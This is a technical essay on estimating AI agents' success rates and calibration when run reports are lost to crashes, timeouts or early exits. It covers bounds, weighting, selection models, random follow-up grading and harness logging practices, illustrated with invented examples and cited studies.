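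Researchers already use these methods to evaluate AI, but mainly to handle missing human ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model rates every item, people rate some of them, and a doubly robust estimator combines the two sets of ratings. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) apply a similar estimator to agents in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, where a language model judges every run and human experts check a random sample. On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the estimator's largest bias was below 0.3 points, compared with 24.5 points when the researchers corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates for the judge.

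Ameur and colleagues set the probability of each expert check themselves, so their estimate is unbiased even if the model of success is wrong. An evaluator who loses reports to crashes has no such guarantee, because nobody knows the true probability that a run produces a report.

### Which facts to use

A recorded fact reduces bias only if it predicts both reporting and success. Little and Vartivarian (2005) analysed the other cases in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*. A fact that predicts success but not reporting leaves the bias unchanged but makes the estimate more precise. A fact that predicts only reporting, such as which data centre handled a run, also leaves the bias unchanged and makes the estimate noisier. They conclude that analysts should look first for facts that predict the outcome.

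Confidence stated before launch is promising for correcting the estimate because it exists for every run, including those that crash immediately. But it helps only if it varies between runs. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's confidence before the run averaged 99%, so it could hardly separate likely successes from likely failures.

Weighting on a relevant fact can still make the estimate worse. In another invented example, an agent makes 500 runs on short tasks and 500 on long ones. It reports on 400 of the short runs, with 320 successes, and on 200 of the long ones, with 80 successes. The raw success rate is 67%, and weighting by task length lowers it to 60%. But if users closed the 400 unreported runs early, mostly because they already had what they needed, and 320 of those runs had succeeded, the true rate is 72%. Weighting more than doubled the error because it assumed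 that the unreported long runs succeeded at the same low rate as the reported ones.

Grouping runs by many recorded facts at once can leave too few labelled runs in some groups. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and used only groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labelled runs, these groups covered only 21% of the runs of interest, and with 4,800 they covered 80%. Analysts usually avoid this problem by fitting a regression, such as a logistic model of the chance of reporting. The regression uses information from similar runs, but it adds the assumption that its form is correct.

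### When the exit reason leaves a group empty

The reason a run ended is closely related to success, so it can help correct the estimate, but weighting by it fails when an exit reason has no reports. If a harness stops an agent at the step limit without another turn, every run with the exit reason "step limit" lacks a report. The weight for that group, the number of runs divided by the number of reports, is then undefined.

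Weighting still works when a predictor identifies a group whose outcomes are always known. *Dealing with indeterminate outcomes in antimalarial drug efficacy trials* describes trials in which an outcome can be unclear only if the parasites return, so patients without a recurrence received a weight of one. The researchers tried the weighting model both with and without recurrence as a predictor. Similarly, if one type of agent run always reports, those runs can get a weight of one. Weighting can't correct for a type of run that never reports, because there are no reports to weight.

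*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes groups that are empty by necessity from groups that are empty by chance. Groups that are empty by chance can be common when a fact strongly predicts response. In Little and Vartivarian's simulations with ten groups and such a fact, about one in nine of the smaller samples had a group with no respondents. An evaluator can merge such a group with a similar one or collect more runs. More runs will not help with the step limit, because the harness will stop those runs too.

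Dropping the empty group changes what the estimate measures. If all 250 of A's looping runs had gone unreported, the other 750 would give a success rate of 80%. That is A's success rate when it does not loop, and a user cannot know before launch whether A will loop.

Imputation can hide the fact that some kinds of run have no recorded outcomes. If outcomes are recorded only for runs that ended normally, a regression fitted to those runs will still produce predictions for runs that reached the step limit. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018) warn in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data* that such extrapolation is hard to diagnose and can cause large bias.

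Leaving the exit reason out of the model removes the empty group. But the analyst must then assume that a run stopped at the step limit was as likely to succeed as a finished run of similar length. The browser tests by Yin and colleagues make that assumption hard to believe.

### Facts recorded late in a run

Task length is known at launch, but token counts and tool errors build up during the run. These totals stop growing when a run is killed, so matching runs by total tokens can pair a half-finished attempt at a long task with a completed attempt at a short one.

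Clinical trials can use such information while keeping the stages separate. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) estimates, at each of eight time points, a patient's chance of continuing given everything recorded so far. The analyst then weights the patient by one over the product of these chances. For an invented agent, suppose that 98% of runs with few tool errors by step 50 continue to step 100, and that 60% of runs with many errors by step 100 go on to report. A run that has few errors by step 50 and many by step 100, and then reports, gets a weight of 1 / (0.98 × 0.60), or 1.70. Positivity now has to hold at every point, so some runs with each history must continue.

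A crash can also destroy the counts. *Inverse Probability Weighting with Missing Predictors of Treatment Assignment or Missingness* recommends imputing the missing values several times, calculating weights in each completed dataset and averaging the results. It also finds that adding a marker for missing values to the weighting model can reduce bias when the gaps depend on the values themselves, but can create bias when values are missing at random. A marker for missing counts may not help with agents, because if only crashed runs lose their counts and no crashed run reports, the marker defines another group with no reports.

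### Weighting a calibration curve

The same weights can adjust a calibration curve, which plots the success rate at each stated probability. Suppose agent A stated either 90% or 50% at the end of each reported run.

| Stated probability (invented example) | Short tasks: successes / reports | Long tasks: successes / reports | Success rate, unweighted | Success rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
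| 90% | 340 / 400 | 60 / 100 | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 92 / 140 | 68 / 160 | 53.3% | 51.5% |

At 90%, the weighted successes are 340 × 1.11 + 60 × 1.54, or about 470. The same calculation gives about 598 weighted reports, so the weighted success rate is 78.6%. Both success rates fall because reports on long tasks now count for more.

This correction needs a stronger assumption than correcting the success rate does. Within each task length, the unreported runs must match the reported ones both in success rate and in the probabilities the agent would have stated. If unsure runs time out more often than confident ones on equally long tasks, the weights will not restore the right mix of unsure and confident runs.

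Checking the outcomes of the 200 unreported runs would not determine the calibration curve either, because we still wouldn't know what confidence A would have stated in each one. Of these runs, 40 succeeded. If A would have stated 90% in all 200 runs, its success rate at 90% would be 440 out of 700, or 63%, and its rate at 50% would stay at 53%. A would then be overconfident by 27 points at 90% and slightly underconfident at 50%. If A would have stated 50% in all 200 runs, its success rate at 90% would stay at 80% and its rate at 50% would fall to 40%, making it overconfident by 10 points at both levels.

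## What can be concluded when the cause of the loss is not recorded?

An evaluator who doesn't know why reports are missing can still put the success rate within a range, which is narrow if few reports are missing. For the invented agent A, the range is 56% to 76%. To narrow it, the evaluator must assume something about the unreported runs or find out how some of them ended. Grading a random sample of the unreported runs requires the weakest assumptions and usually gives the most precise answer.

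### The range that needs no assumption

Suppose again that the evaluator knows the outcome only of runs that reported. Agent A has 560 known successes and 200 unknown outcomes. If every unreported run failed, 56% of its 1,000 runs succeeded, and if every one succeeded, 76% did. With p1 for the success rate of the reported runs and π for coverage,

πp1 ≤ p ≤ πp1 + (1 − π)

*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) derived these worst-case bounds and applied them to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (21 men) and 59% (63 men). The interviewers found only 14 of 31 women, so the range for women was wider, from 10% to 65%.

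The width of the range is 1 − π, the share of runs without a report. If A made 100,000 runs with the same proportions, the range would still be 56% to 76%. Sorting the runs by task length doesn't narrow it either. A's success rate is between 72% and 82% on short tasks and between 32% and 67% on long ones, and combining the two gives 56% to 76% again.

Some agent studies lose so few runs that the range is very narrow. *From Evidence to Action* has no score for 11 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments, so the range for a success rate over all of them is only about half a percentage point wide. In the scientific tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues, the range would be about 19 points wide, almost as wide as A's.

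An average score can be harder to bound than a success rate. On the galaxy task, Wiedmann and colleagues excluded seven of 1,647 completed runs because their scores were extreme outliers. If an unfinished run could have scored that badly, the average has no useful lower limit. An evaluator can still bound the share of runs that would have passed a chosen threshold, because each run either passes or fails.

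Some statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar conservative analysis in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data can establish without further assumptions. The ranges for agents A and B are still useful, because they show that the reports are not enough to rank them. B's success rate is between 63.7% and 65.7%, well inside A's range, so A could be anywhere from 9.7 points behind to 12.3 points ahead.

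### What each assumption costs

Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible values but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range.

| Assumption about A's 200 unreported runs (invented example) | Success rate | How it could be wrong |
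|---|---|---|
| None | 56–76% | Only if the recorded outcomes are wrong |
| They succeeded no more often than the reported runs | 56–70% | Users may close sessions once they have what they need |
| They succeeded no more often than timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench (11.8%) | 56–58.4% | The tasks or the causes of the loss may differ |
| They succeeded as often as reported runs of the same length | 67.7% | Failing runs may lose their reports more often |

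A's true rate is 60%, so the last two assumptions give a wrong answer. The Terminal-Bench figure comes from real measurements, but 20% of A's unreported runs succeeded, not 11.8%.

Assuming that unreported runs do no better than reported ones seems safe for benchmarks, where runs that break off usually do worse. The assumption is less safe when runs broke off for several reasons. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested a similar assumption on a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. About half of those invited took part, but government records gave everyone's employment and earnings, so the researchers knew the right answers. The share employed before the lockdown was 57%, and the worst-case range was 30% to 83%.

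The researchers had randomly offered some people money to take part. Those who joined only because of the money were more likely to have been employed before the lockdown than those who would have joined anyway. This suggested that reluctant people were more often employed, so the researchers assumed that nonparticipants were employed at least as often as participants. They made the same kind of assumption for five other measures of employment and earnings. These assumptions made the ranges much narrower, but none of the six contained the true value.

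Dutz and colleagues suggest that the survey had two kinds of nonparticipant. Some saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because their time was valuable. Others never saw it, and they tended to have weaker ties to work. An agent's unreported runs may also differ in kind, since some may have been stuck in loops while others may have had satisfied users who left early.

Knowing even some of the causes helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, treated test results lost through careless data collection as missing at random, because the carelessness had nothing to do with a person's HIV status. This narrowed the range. Suppose the evaluator of agent A knew that a disk fault had erased 50 of the 200 missing reports at random. The other 950 runs include 560 known successes and 150 unknown outcomes, so the range shrinks to between 58.9% and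 74.7%.

### How well would the missing runs have to do?

An evaluator comparing two agents can calculate the tipping point, which is the success rate among unreported runs at which the answer would change. Agent B's checked success rate is 64.2%. To beat it, A needs more than 642 successes, and its reports contain 560. A is therefore better only if more than 82 of its 200 unreported runs, or 41%, succeeded. If nobody had checked B's 20 unreported runs either, the tipping point would be between 38.5% and 48.5%, depending on how many of them succeeded.

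The evaluator must then judge whether 41% is plausible. The timed-out runs that Buchanan and colleagues graded passed far less often, and so did unfinished runs in the browser tests. B is very probably better if limits stopped most of A's unreported runs, but A could be better if users closed most of them.

The causes may also be mixed in unknown proportions, a problem that *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) addresses for comparisons between treatments. Suppose some of A's unreported runs succeeded at the 70% rate of its reported runs, and the rest at the 11.8% rate of timed-out runs. A then beats B only if more than about half of the 200 unreported runs are in the first group. An engineer who knows the system may find it easier to judge that share than to guess the success rate of the unreported runs.

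Tipping points fit into a wider approach called pattern-mixture modelling, which gives runs with and without reports separate success rates and combines them according to their shares. A shift parameter, δ, links the two rates. For a yes-or-no outcome, it works on the logarithm of the odds of success:

log odds for an unreported run = log odds for a similar reported run + δ

A δ of 0 corresponds to MAR. Analysts cannot estimate δ from the data, as *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) explains, so they try a series of values. The table shows the results for agent A, with similar runs defined by task length.

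| Odds of success compared with similar reported runs (invented example) | δ | A's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 67.7% |
| Half | −0.69 | 64.6% |
| A quarter | −1.39 | 61.7% |
| A tenth | −2.30 | 59.0% |

A loses its lead over B when the odds fall to a little under half. According to *Remiod* (2022), a conclusion based on MAR is robust if only an implausibly large shift would overturn it. A's lead is not robust by this standard, because the shift in real runs can be much larger than the one that erases the lead. In the browser tests, the text version of Claude Opus 4.7 had odds of passing about a tenth as high in unfinished runs as in finished ones.

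The size of the shift also depends on the model. If the analyst ignores task length, A keeps its lead until the odds fall to about 30% of those for reported runs, which makes the lead look more robust. Both models require the same 82 successes. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) warns against interpreting a tipping point without its assumptions. Stating the tipping point as a success rate, 41% here, makes it easier to compare with evidence from other runs.

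### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a model in the 1970s that estimates how strongly selection and outcomes are related, so that the analyst does not have to choose a shift. His original version was for outcomes such as wages. A version for agents, where the outcome is success or failure, has two equations:

Success: Y = 1 if a(X) + e > 0

Reporting: R = 1 if b(X, Z) + u > 0

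X stands for recorded facts that may affect both success and reporting, and Z for something that affects only reporting. The terms e and u stand for everything unrecorded, such as whether the agent was stuck. Under the model's assumptions, e and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that unrecorded conditions that favor success also tend to favor reporting.

Without X and Z, the only useful numbers in agent A's file are the share of runs it reported, 80%, and the success rate among those runs, 70%. As *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) points out, two such numbers cannot determine the model's three unknowns, which here are the overall success rate, the reporting rate and ρ. If ρ is 0, A's overall success rate is 70%, and if ρ is about 0.67, it is 60%. Both fit the file exactly. As ρ falls from 1 to −1, the overall success rate rises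 from 56% to 76%, the same range as the worst-case bounds.

Recorded facts such as task length provide more data for the estimate. But if the selection and outcome equations use the same facts, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on the assumed shapes of the equations and the assumption of a normal distribution. Manski warned in 1988 that small errors in these assumptions can cause large bias, so *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) calls for at least one variable that affects selection but does not directly affect the outcome. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) says such a variable is often impossible to find.

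The payments in the Norwegian survey were a good candidate, because the researchers assigned them at random and a payment in 2020 could not change whether someone had a job before the lockdown. The Heckman model estimated that 83% of people had been employed, and a simpler model that assumed a straight-line relationship estimated 77%. The true figure was 57%. The randomisation was sound, but both models used the people who responded to money to predict the behaviour of people who may never have seen the invitation.

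### Asking for reports at random

An evaluator of agents can create such a variable by asking for reports at random. Suppose the harness randomly chooses half of the runs and asks the agent for a progress report at a random step in each. Some runs that later crash will then have a report. Suppose also that the evaluator grades the final result of every run that has a report, even if the agent made the report midway.

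Imagine that agent A makes 2,000 runs in this way. The 1,000 runs without a request give the usual 800 reports and 560 successes. The 1,000 with a request give 900 reports and 580 successes. The two halves should have the same true success rate, so their reported success rates should also match if missing reports cause no bias. Instead, the rates are 70% without a request and 64.4% with one, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.015).

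The 100 extra reports added only 20 successes, so the runs that reported only because of the request succeeded about 20% of the time. The worst-case range for the half with requests is 58% to 68%, inside the earlier range of 56% to 76%. If the remaining 100 unreported runs also succeeded 20% of the time, A's success rate is 60%.

That last step is risky. In the Norwegian survey, people who would have taken part without payment had earned about $3,700 a month before the lockdown. Those who took part only because of the payment had earned about $6,800, although this estimate is imprecise. The average for the whole population was about $3,100, so continuing the upward trend would have badly overestimated the earnings of those who never took part. Similarly, a run that reports when asked may differ from one whose machine fails before the request arrives.

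Asking for a midway report must also not change whether the agent succeeds. A question about progress might make a looping agent notice its mistake, or use up tokens it needs to finish. Asking a separate copy of the agent avoids this. The evaluator should still keep confidence stated midway separate from confidence stated at the end.

Randomising the time limit does not work, because extra time can change whether the agent succeeds as well as whether it reports. Suppose 1,000 runs under a longer limit gave 900 reports, 720 of them successes, for a worst-case range of 72% to 82%. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that the limit had no effect on success would take the overlap between this range and the one for the original limit, and conclude that A succeeds 72% to 76% of the time. Its true rate under the original limit is 60%. Randomising a grace period for writing the report would be valid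 if the harness first froze the agent's work.

### Using a language model to read the transcripts

Saved transcripts can also narrow the range. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) used language models to read customer-service conversations, including those with no customer rating. They assumed that, among customers with the same true rating, the model's judgement was unrelated to whether the customer had submitted a rating, but not that the judgement was accurate. In partly simulated tests, the method narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89%.

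For agent A, suppose a model reads all 1,000 transcripts and labels each run a success or a failure. Among the reported runs, it labels 90% of the real successes and 20% of the real failures as successes. It also labels 68 of the 200 unreported runs, or 34%, as successes. If its error rates are the same for those runs, their success rate p0 satisfies

0.9p0 + 0.2(1 − p0) = 0.34

The solution is p0 = 20%, which gives the correct overall rate of 60%. But the model's error rates may well be different on unreported runs, because a transcript that stops abruptly lacks the closing message that could help the model recognise a success. If the model recognised only 70% of the successes among unreported runs, it would label 30% of all unreported runs as successes. The same calculation would then put p0 at about 14% and A's overall rate at 58.9%.

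### Grading a random sample of the missing runs

The most direct solution is to find out how some of the unreported runs ended. Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) proposed this approach for postal surveys, where visiting everyone who didn't reply would cost too much. *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2009) describes their procedure, in which researchers post questionnaires to everyone in the sample, list those who have not replied by the deadline, and make an extra effort to reach some of them. Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how to divide the budget between letters and visits to reach a given precision at the lowest cost.

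For agent A, the evaluator randomly selects 50 of the 200 unreported runs and grades what they left behind. Suppose 10 had succeeded, or 20%. The estimate for all 1,000 runs is then

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60

Grading only 50 of the 200 runs gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, which is small because the uncertain runs are only a fifth of the total. Grading 20 would give about 3 points, and grading 100 about 1 point. These margins apply to the 1,000 runs that A made. For new runs on similar tasks, the margin is nearly 4 points, because the 1,000 runs are a sample. A's deficit of 4.2 points against B is therefore clear for the runs already made but not quite statistically significant for future ones.

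Following up a random sample of the runs with missing reports requires no theory of why the reports are missing. The sample may include loops, crashes and sessions that satisfied users closed, and random selection represents each in the right proportion on average. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) sets out the conditions for this to work. The evaluator must select the runs by a known random rule, every type of missing run must have a chance of being selected, and the recorded data must be able to explain why some follow-ups succeed and others fail.

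Follow-up often fails in surveys. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) illustrates a design in which interviewers try to visit about 30 people who had not answered online and complete 15 interviews. A's evaluator could have the same problem if a crash had deleted some of the workspaces. Suppose 40 of the 50 selected runs can be graded and 8 of those succeeded. The success rate for all 50 is then between 16% and 36%. Before adding sampling error, this puts A's overall rate between 59.2% and 63.2%, which is still much narrower than the original range.

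To grade a run later, the evaluator needs a list of every launch, the agent's final files or database, and a working copy of the original check. Rerunning the task is not a substitute, because the new run may end differently. Later grading can also disagree with the original grading. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran the Terminal-Bench graders on saved output, and 16 runs originally recorded as passes failed, while none changed from fail to pass. An evaluator should therefore regrade some reported runs in the same way to see whether later grading is stricter.

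To be certain that B beats A, the evaluator would have to grade far more runs than a good estimate requires. They would need to find at least 119 failures among A's unreported runs, because A could then not reach B's 642 successes even if all its other unreported runs succeeded. If 80% of the unreported runs failed, this would take about 150 checks. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the same stopping rule to choose between classifiers, where labelling can end once the remaining labels could not change which classifier wins.

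The table compares what each method needs and what it gives for agent A.

| Method | Main assumption | Extra work | A's success rate (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | None about the unreported runs | None | 56–76% |
| Bounds with a direction | Unreported runs did no better than reported ones | None | 56–70% |
| Pattern-mixture model | Their odds of success were between a tenth and a half of those for similar reported runs | Choosing and defending the shift | 59–65% |
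| Selection model without a variable that affects only reporting | The unrecorded influences are jointly normal | Fitting the model | Anywhere from 56% to 76% |
| Random requests for a report | Requests do not change success | New runs with extra requests | 58–68% |
| Model reads the transcripts | It is equally accurate with and without a report | Saved transcripts and a model to read them | 60%, if the assumption holds |
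| Random follow-up | The saved work is complete and the check still works | Grading 50 runs | 60%, within about 2 points |

If the final states exist, random follow-up is usually the best choice. If they do not, the evaluator can publish the worst-case range and the tipping point with almost no effort, so that readers can apply their own assumptions. A selection model is hard to recommend for this purpose unless the evaluator randomised the requests in advance, and even then the Norwegian results are a reason for caution.

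### How overconfident could agent A be?

The same reasoning gives bounds on calibration, but they are wider because both the outcome and the stated confidence are missing. Suppose, as before, that agent A states 70% in every report, so its reported runs show no overconfidence. If c̄0 is the mean confidence it would have stated in the unreported runs and p0 is their success rate,

overconfidence over all runs = (1 − π)(c̄0 − p0)

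If nothing is known about the unreported runs, A could have stated 100% confidence in all of them and failed every time, or stated 0% and always succeeded. Its overconfidence is therefore between −20 and +20 points, where a negative number means underconfidence. If the evaluator checks the outcomes of all 200 unreported runs and finds that 20% succeeded, the range narrows to between −4 and +16 points. Grading only 50 of them gives nearly the same range, with about 2 points of sampling error at each end.

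To narrow the range further, the evaluator must assume something about the missing confidence estimates. If A would never have stated more than its usual 70%, its overconfidence is at most 10 points. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates fell during the run and rose again once the code was finished, and nobody knows which of those levels an interrupted agent would have reported. The assumption is therefore uncertain even for runs that were going badly, where it sounds reasonable.

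Checking the outcomes of the unreported runs does not narrow the range of possible values for expected calibration error (ECE). If A would have stated 20% in each unreported run, its ECE is 0. If it would have stated 0% in the 40 that succeeded and 100% in the 160 that failed, its ECE is 0.20, which is also the highest value possible when the outcomes are unknown. The range is much narrower for agent B because it left only 20 runs unreported. If B states 65% in every report, its ECE cannot exceed 0.02.

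## How can runs be recorded so that a missing report is noticed?

An evaluator can notice missing reports by comparing the reports with a list of launched runs that stays complete even when an agent crashes. Software companies had this problem before AI agents existed, because a crashed program often can't send the data that would reveal the crash. Many of their solutions also work for agents.

The table lists six steps in the order in which a harness would carry them out.

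| Step | Loss it exposes |
|---|---|
| Log the launch before the agent starts | Runs that fail before producing anything |
| Record a sign of life at regular intervals | Runs that hang without ending |
| Write each event to disk as it occurs | Work done shortly before a crash |
| Have a separate process record why the run ended | Crashes, kills and limits that otherwise all look like silence |
| Save the final state | Finished work whose report went missing |
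| Check the outcome without using the report | False claims of success, and successes that nobody reported |

### Counting launches

Missing reports can look like an improvement if nobody counts how many should have arrived. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft experiment with a new screen for rating Skype calls. Ratings rose by a surprisingly large 8%, but a bug in the new version had stopped it from submitting poor ratings. When the team fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, they found no statistical difference in ratings.

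Skype's main remedy is to pair each record from a user's device with a record of the same call on its servers, which lose almost no records. If the server has a record and the device's never arrives, the team counts the device's record as lost. For an agent, the launch entry replaces the server's record. It should include a run number, the task, the model and the limits, and the harness should store it on a different machine from the agent.

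The harness also has to write the entry before the agent starts. Skype's method covers only calls that reached the server, so it can't measure losses among attempts that never got through. Similarly, if the harness waited for the model's first response before writing the entry, the list would omit every run that failed before then.

When no server record exists, Skype numbers the records from each device and looks for gaps. If records 1, 2, 3 and 5 arrive, record 4 is missing. In a comparison on more than a billion calls, this method's estimate of the loss was within half a percentage point of the server method's, though consistently lower. The method can't detect that the last record in a sequence is missing, because no later number follows it. An agent's self-report is usually the last record of its run, so numbering the events within a run won't show that the report is missing. Numbering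 the runs is more useful, since a jump from run 411 to run 413 shows that an entry is missing from the launch list.

### Signs of life

A hung run produces neither a report nor an error. If the harness records the time and the current step every minute, the evaluator can see when progress stopped. The step is needed because the harness may keep recording the time while the agent waits forever for a reply. A looping agent is harder to spot because its step count keeps rising, so the harness should also count repeated commands.

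*Crashes*, a page in Mozilla's developer documentation, describes a similar safeguard in Firefox. While the browser is running normally, it saves a record of the session to disk, which it can submit later if the main process dies. Firefox first saves this record 60 seconds after startup, so an earlier crash leaves none. It then updates the record at least every five minutes, so the information can be slightly out of date. A harness can avoid the 60-second gap by marking every run "unfinished" at launch and changing the entry only when the run ends properly.

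A hang can also prevent other runs from starting, and those runs won't appear in a list of launches. The software engineer Gil Tene calls a similar problem in speed tests "coordinated omission". *How NOT to Measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) gives the example of a server that answers 100 requests a second, each in 1 millisecond, for 100 seconds and then freezes for another 100 seconds. A testing program that waits for each answer before sending the next request records 10,000 answers of 1 millisecond and one of 100 seconds, for an average of 10.9 milliseconds. If it had kept sending requests on schedule, another 10,000 would have waited an average of 50 seconds, and the overall average would have been about 25 seconds.

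In an invented example for agents, a monitor is supposed to start a short run every minute, but it waits for the previous run to end. The service works for 900 minutes, with 80% of runs succeeding, and then hangs for 100 minutes. The monitor's file shows 720 successes in 901 runs, or 80%. If every request during the hang would have failed, a user who started a run at a random minute had a 72% chance of success. The other 99 runs never launched, so even a complete list of launches would omit them. An evaluator should therefore record the planned runs too, and start them on schedule where possible.

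### Writing events to disk

Many monitoring tools hold data in memory and send it in batches, which is efficient but loses any unsent data if the process dies. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, stores each operation as a "span" with a start and an end. A tool call can be one span, and the whole run can be a longer span around it. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies that the standard batching component sends only finished spans. By default, it sends them up to five seconds apart and drops spans once 2,048 are waiting.

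If the operating system kills an agent's process, the last batch and every unfinished span are lost. This includes the span for the whole run, which stays open until the run ends. The evaluator may then see a few tool calls but no entry for the run they belonged to, and anyone who counts run entries will miss that run. The specification allows developers to add code that executes when a span starts, so a harness can record the run when it starts.

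Data can also be lost after it leaves the agent's process. OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives data and passes it on, normally queues it in memory and loses the queue in a crash. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* recommends a write-ahead log for important data: the Collector saves the data to disk before trying to send it, then tries again from the saved copy after a restart. Data can still be lost if the disk fails or fills up, or if the destination stays unavailable for longer than the retry limit (five minutes by default).

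A write-ahead log in the Collector doesn't protect events that the agent's process hasn't yet sent. The harness should therefore write each event immediately to a file outside the agent's container, so that it survives if the container is deleted. If the agent in the auth.ts example ran out of memory just after its tests passed, the file would show the edit and the passing tests but no closing message, which is enough to tell a lost report from abandoned work.

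The self-report should also be a small record of its own, so that a one-line report does not depend on the delivery of a long transcript. In a laboratory test, Gupchup and colleagues cut the size of a record from 24 to 3 kilobytes, and losses fell from 30% to 4%. That test involved data sent by an app, so the figures may not apply to agents.

### Recording why a run ended

Mozilla's *Crash ping* describes the short notice, called a crash ping, that Firefox sends to Mozilla after a crash. One component of the browser sends pings about crashes of the main process only after Firefox has restarted successfully. On its own, this component would miss users who never reopened the browser, who may include those with the worst crashes.

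Firefox therefore has a second way to send the ping. According to Mozilla's *Crash Reporter*, a separate program starts after the crash and launches another program that sends the ping without waiting for a restart. Mozilla is replacing this ping with a newer one, but a harness can copy the design. A supervising process outside the agent's container should record whether the run ended normally, hit a limit, ran out of memory, lost its connection or stopped at a user's request.

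A power cut can also stop the supervisor, leaving an entry with no ending in the launch list on the other machine. Once the run's time limit has passed, the evaluator can mark the run "cause unknown" and keep it in the total.

Inspect can rebuild much of the record after a crash. Its recovery command combines the incomplete log with the buffer of unsaved data, if someone runs it within the three days that the buffer is kept. The recovered log includes runs that were still in progress, so the evaluator can see what the agents were doing. Inspect marks these runs as cancelled. Its retry commands recover the log automatically and run them again.

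UK AISI warns that retrying stalled runs can go on forever. A few runs hang, someone kills the process, and the retry starts the same runs, which hang again. Developers can break the cycle by setting Inspect to record stalled runs as errors. This also makes the measurement less biased, because repeating a stalled run until it finishes introduces the same bias as retrying a crash.

If every expected run then has a final result or error, Inspect gives the recovered log the status "success". This status means that the evaluation is complete, whether or not the agents succeeded, so readers should also check the number of errors. Another setting limits how many stalled runs Inspect will close this way, for example to 10% of the expected runs. Without a limit, a provider outage that interrupted most of the runs could produce a log that looks complete.

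### Saving and checking the final state

Before the harness deletes an agent's workspace, it should save the files or database that the agent changed, because any later grading of unreported runs depends on them.

If saving every workspace costs too much, one option is to save the workspaces of all runs that left no report and a random sample of the rest. The sample of reported runs is needed to check whether later grading is stricter than the original grading.

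The grader should not see the agent's closing message. The message may be false, and unreported runs don't have one, so a grader who reads it could judge reported and unreported runs by different standards. A check that uses only the final state can treat every launch the same way.

### Asking for reports before and during a run

A harness can ask for the agent's confidence before the run and at intervals during it, so that the latest answer is still available if the run crashes. If it asks at launch and every 25 steps, a run that crashes at step 70 still has an estimate from step 50. The harness needs to record the step number with each estimate, because confidence stated midway can be on a very different scale from confidence stated at the end.

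These requests may make the agent worse at its task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared three sets of instructions, all of which asked the agent for its confidence at every step. The comparison used five models and five benchmarks of shopping, household and web tasks.

| What the agent had to report at each step | Average success |
|---|---|
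| Its confidence, with an explanation | 28.6% |
| The same, with earlier answers kept in its history | 27.8% |
| The same again, plus how unclear the user's request was | 27.0% |

Matsnev argues that the decline occurs because the agent has to divide its reasoning between the task and the reports. In runs that failed only with the longest instructions, the agent often debated at length whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to its next action.

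The evidence that longer instructions lower success is weaker than the steady decline suggests. Each average covers about 2,500 runs, so the standard error of the difference between the first and last is about 1.3 points if the runs are independent, nearly as large as the 1.6-point difference. GPT-5.1's results were also uneven. Its success fell from 32.1% with the shortest instructions to 19.2% with the longest on the web tasks, but rose slightly on the household tasks. On the standard shopping tasks, it did best with the middle version. Every agent in the study also reported something, so the study can't show how asking for confidence at all affects success.

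If asking for reports lowered the success rate by 1.6 points, the drop would be small beside the 10-point bias in the invented agent A's success rate, but twice agent B's bias of 0.8 points. An evaluator can limit the drop by asking only every 25 steps or by questioning a separate copy of the agent. Asking in a random half of runs would let the evaluator compare success rates with and without requests. But with 1,000 runs in each half, the margin of error would be about 4 points, too wide to detect a 1.6-point drop.

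A score that combines a run's confidence reports can also mislead. Matsnev combined the confidence from all the steps of a run using a geometric mean. With GPT-5.1 on the standard household tasks, this score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But when Matsnev replaced the agent's confidence reports with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs were longer and the score mostly reflected length. For a run that broke off, the latest estimate and its step number are therefore safer to use than a combined score.

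### Do two agents lose reports at the same rate?

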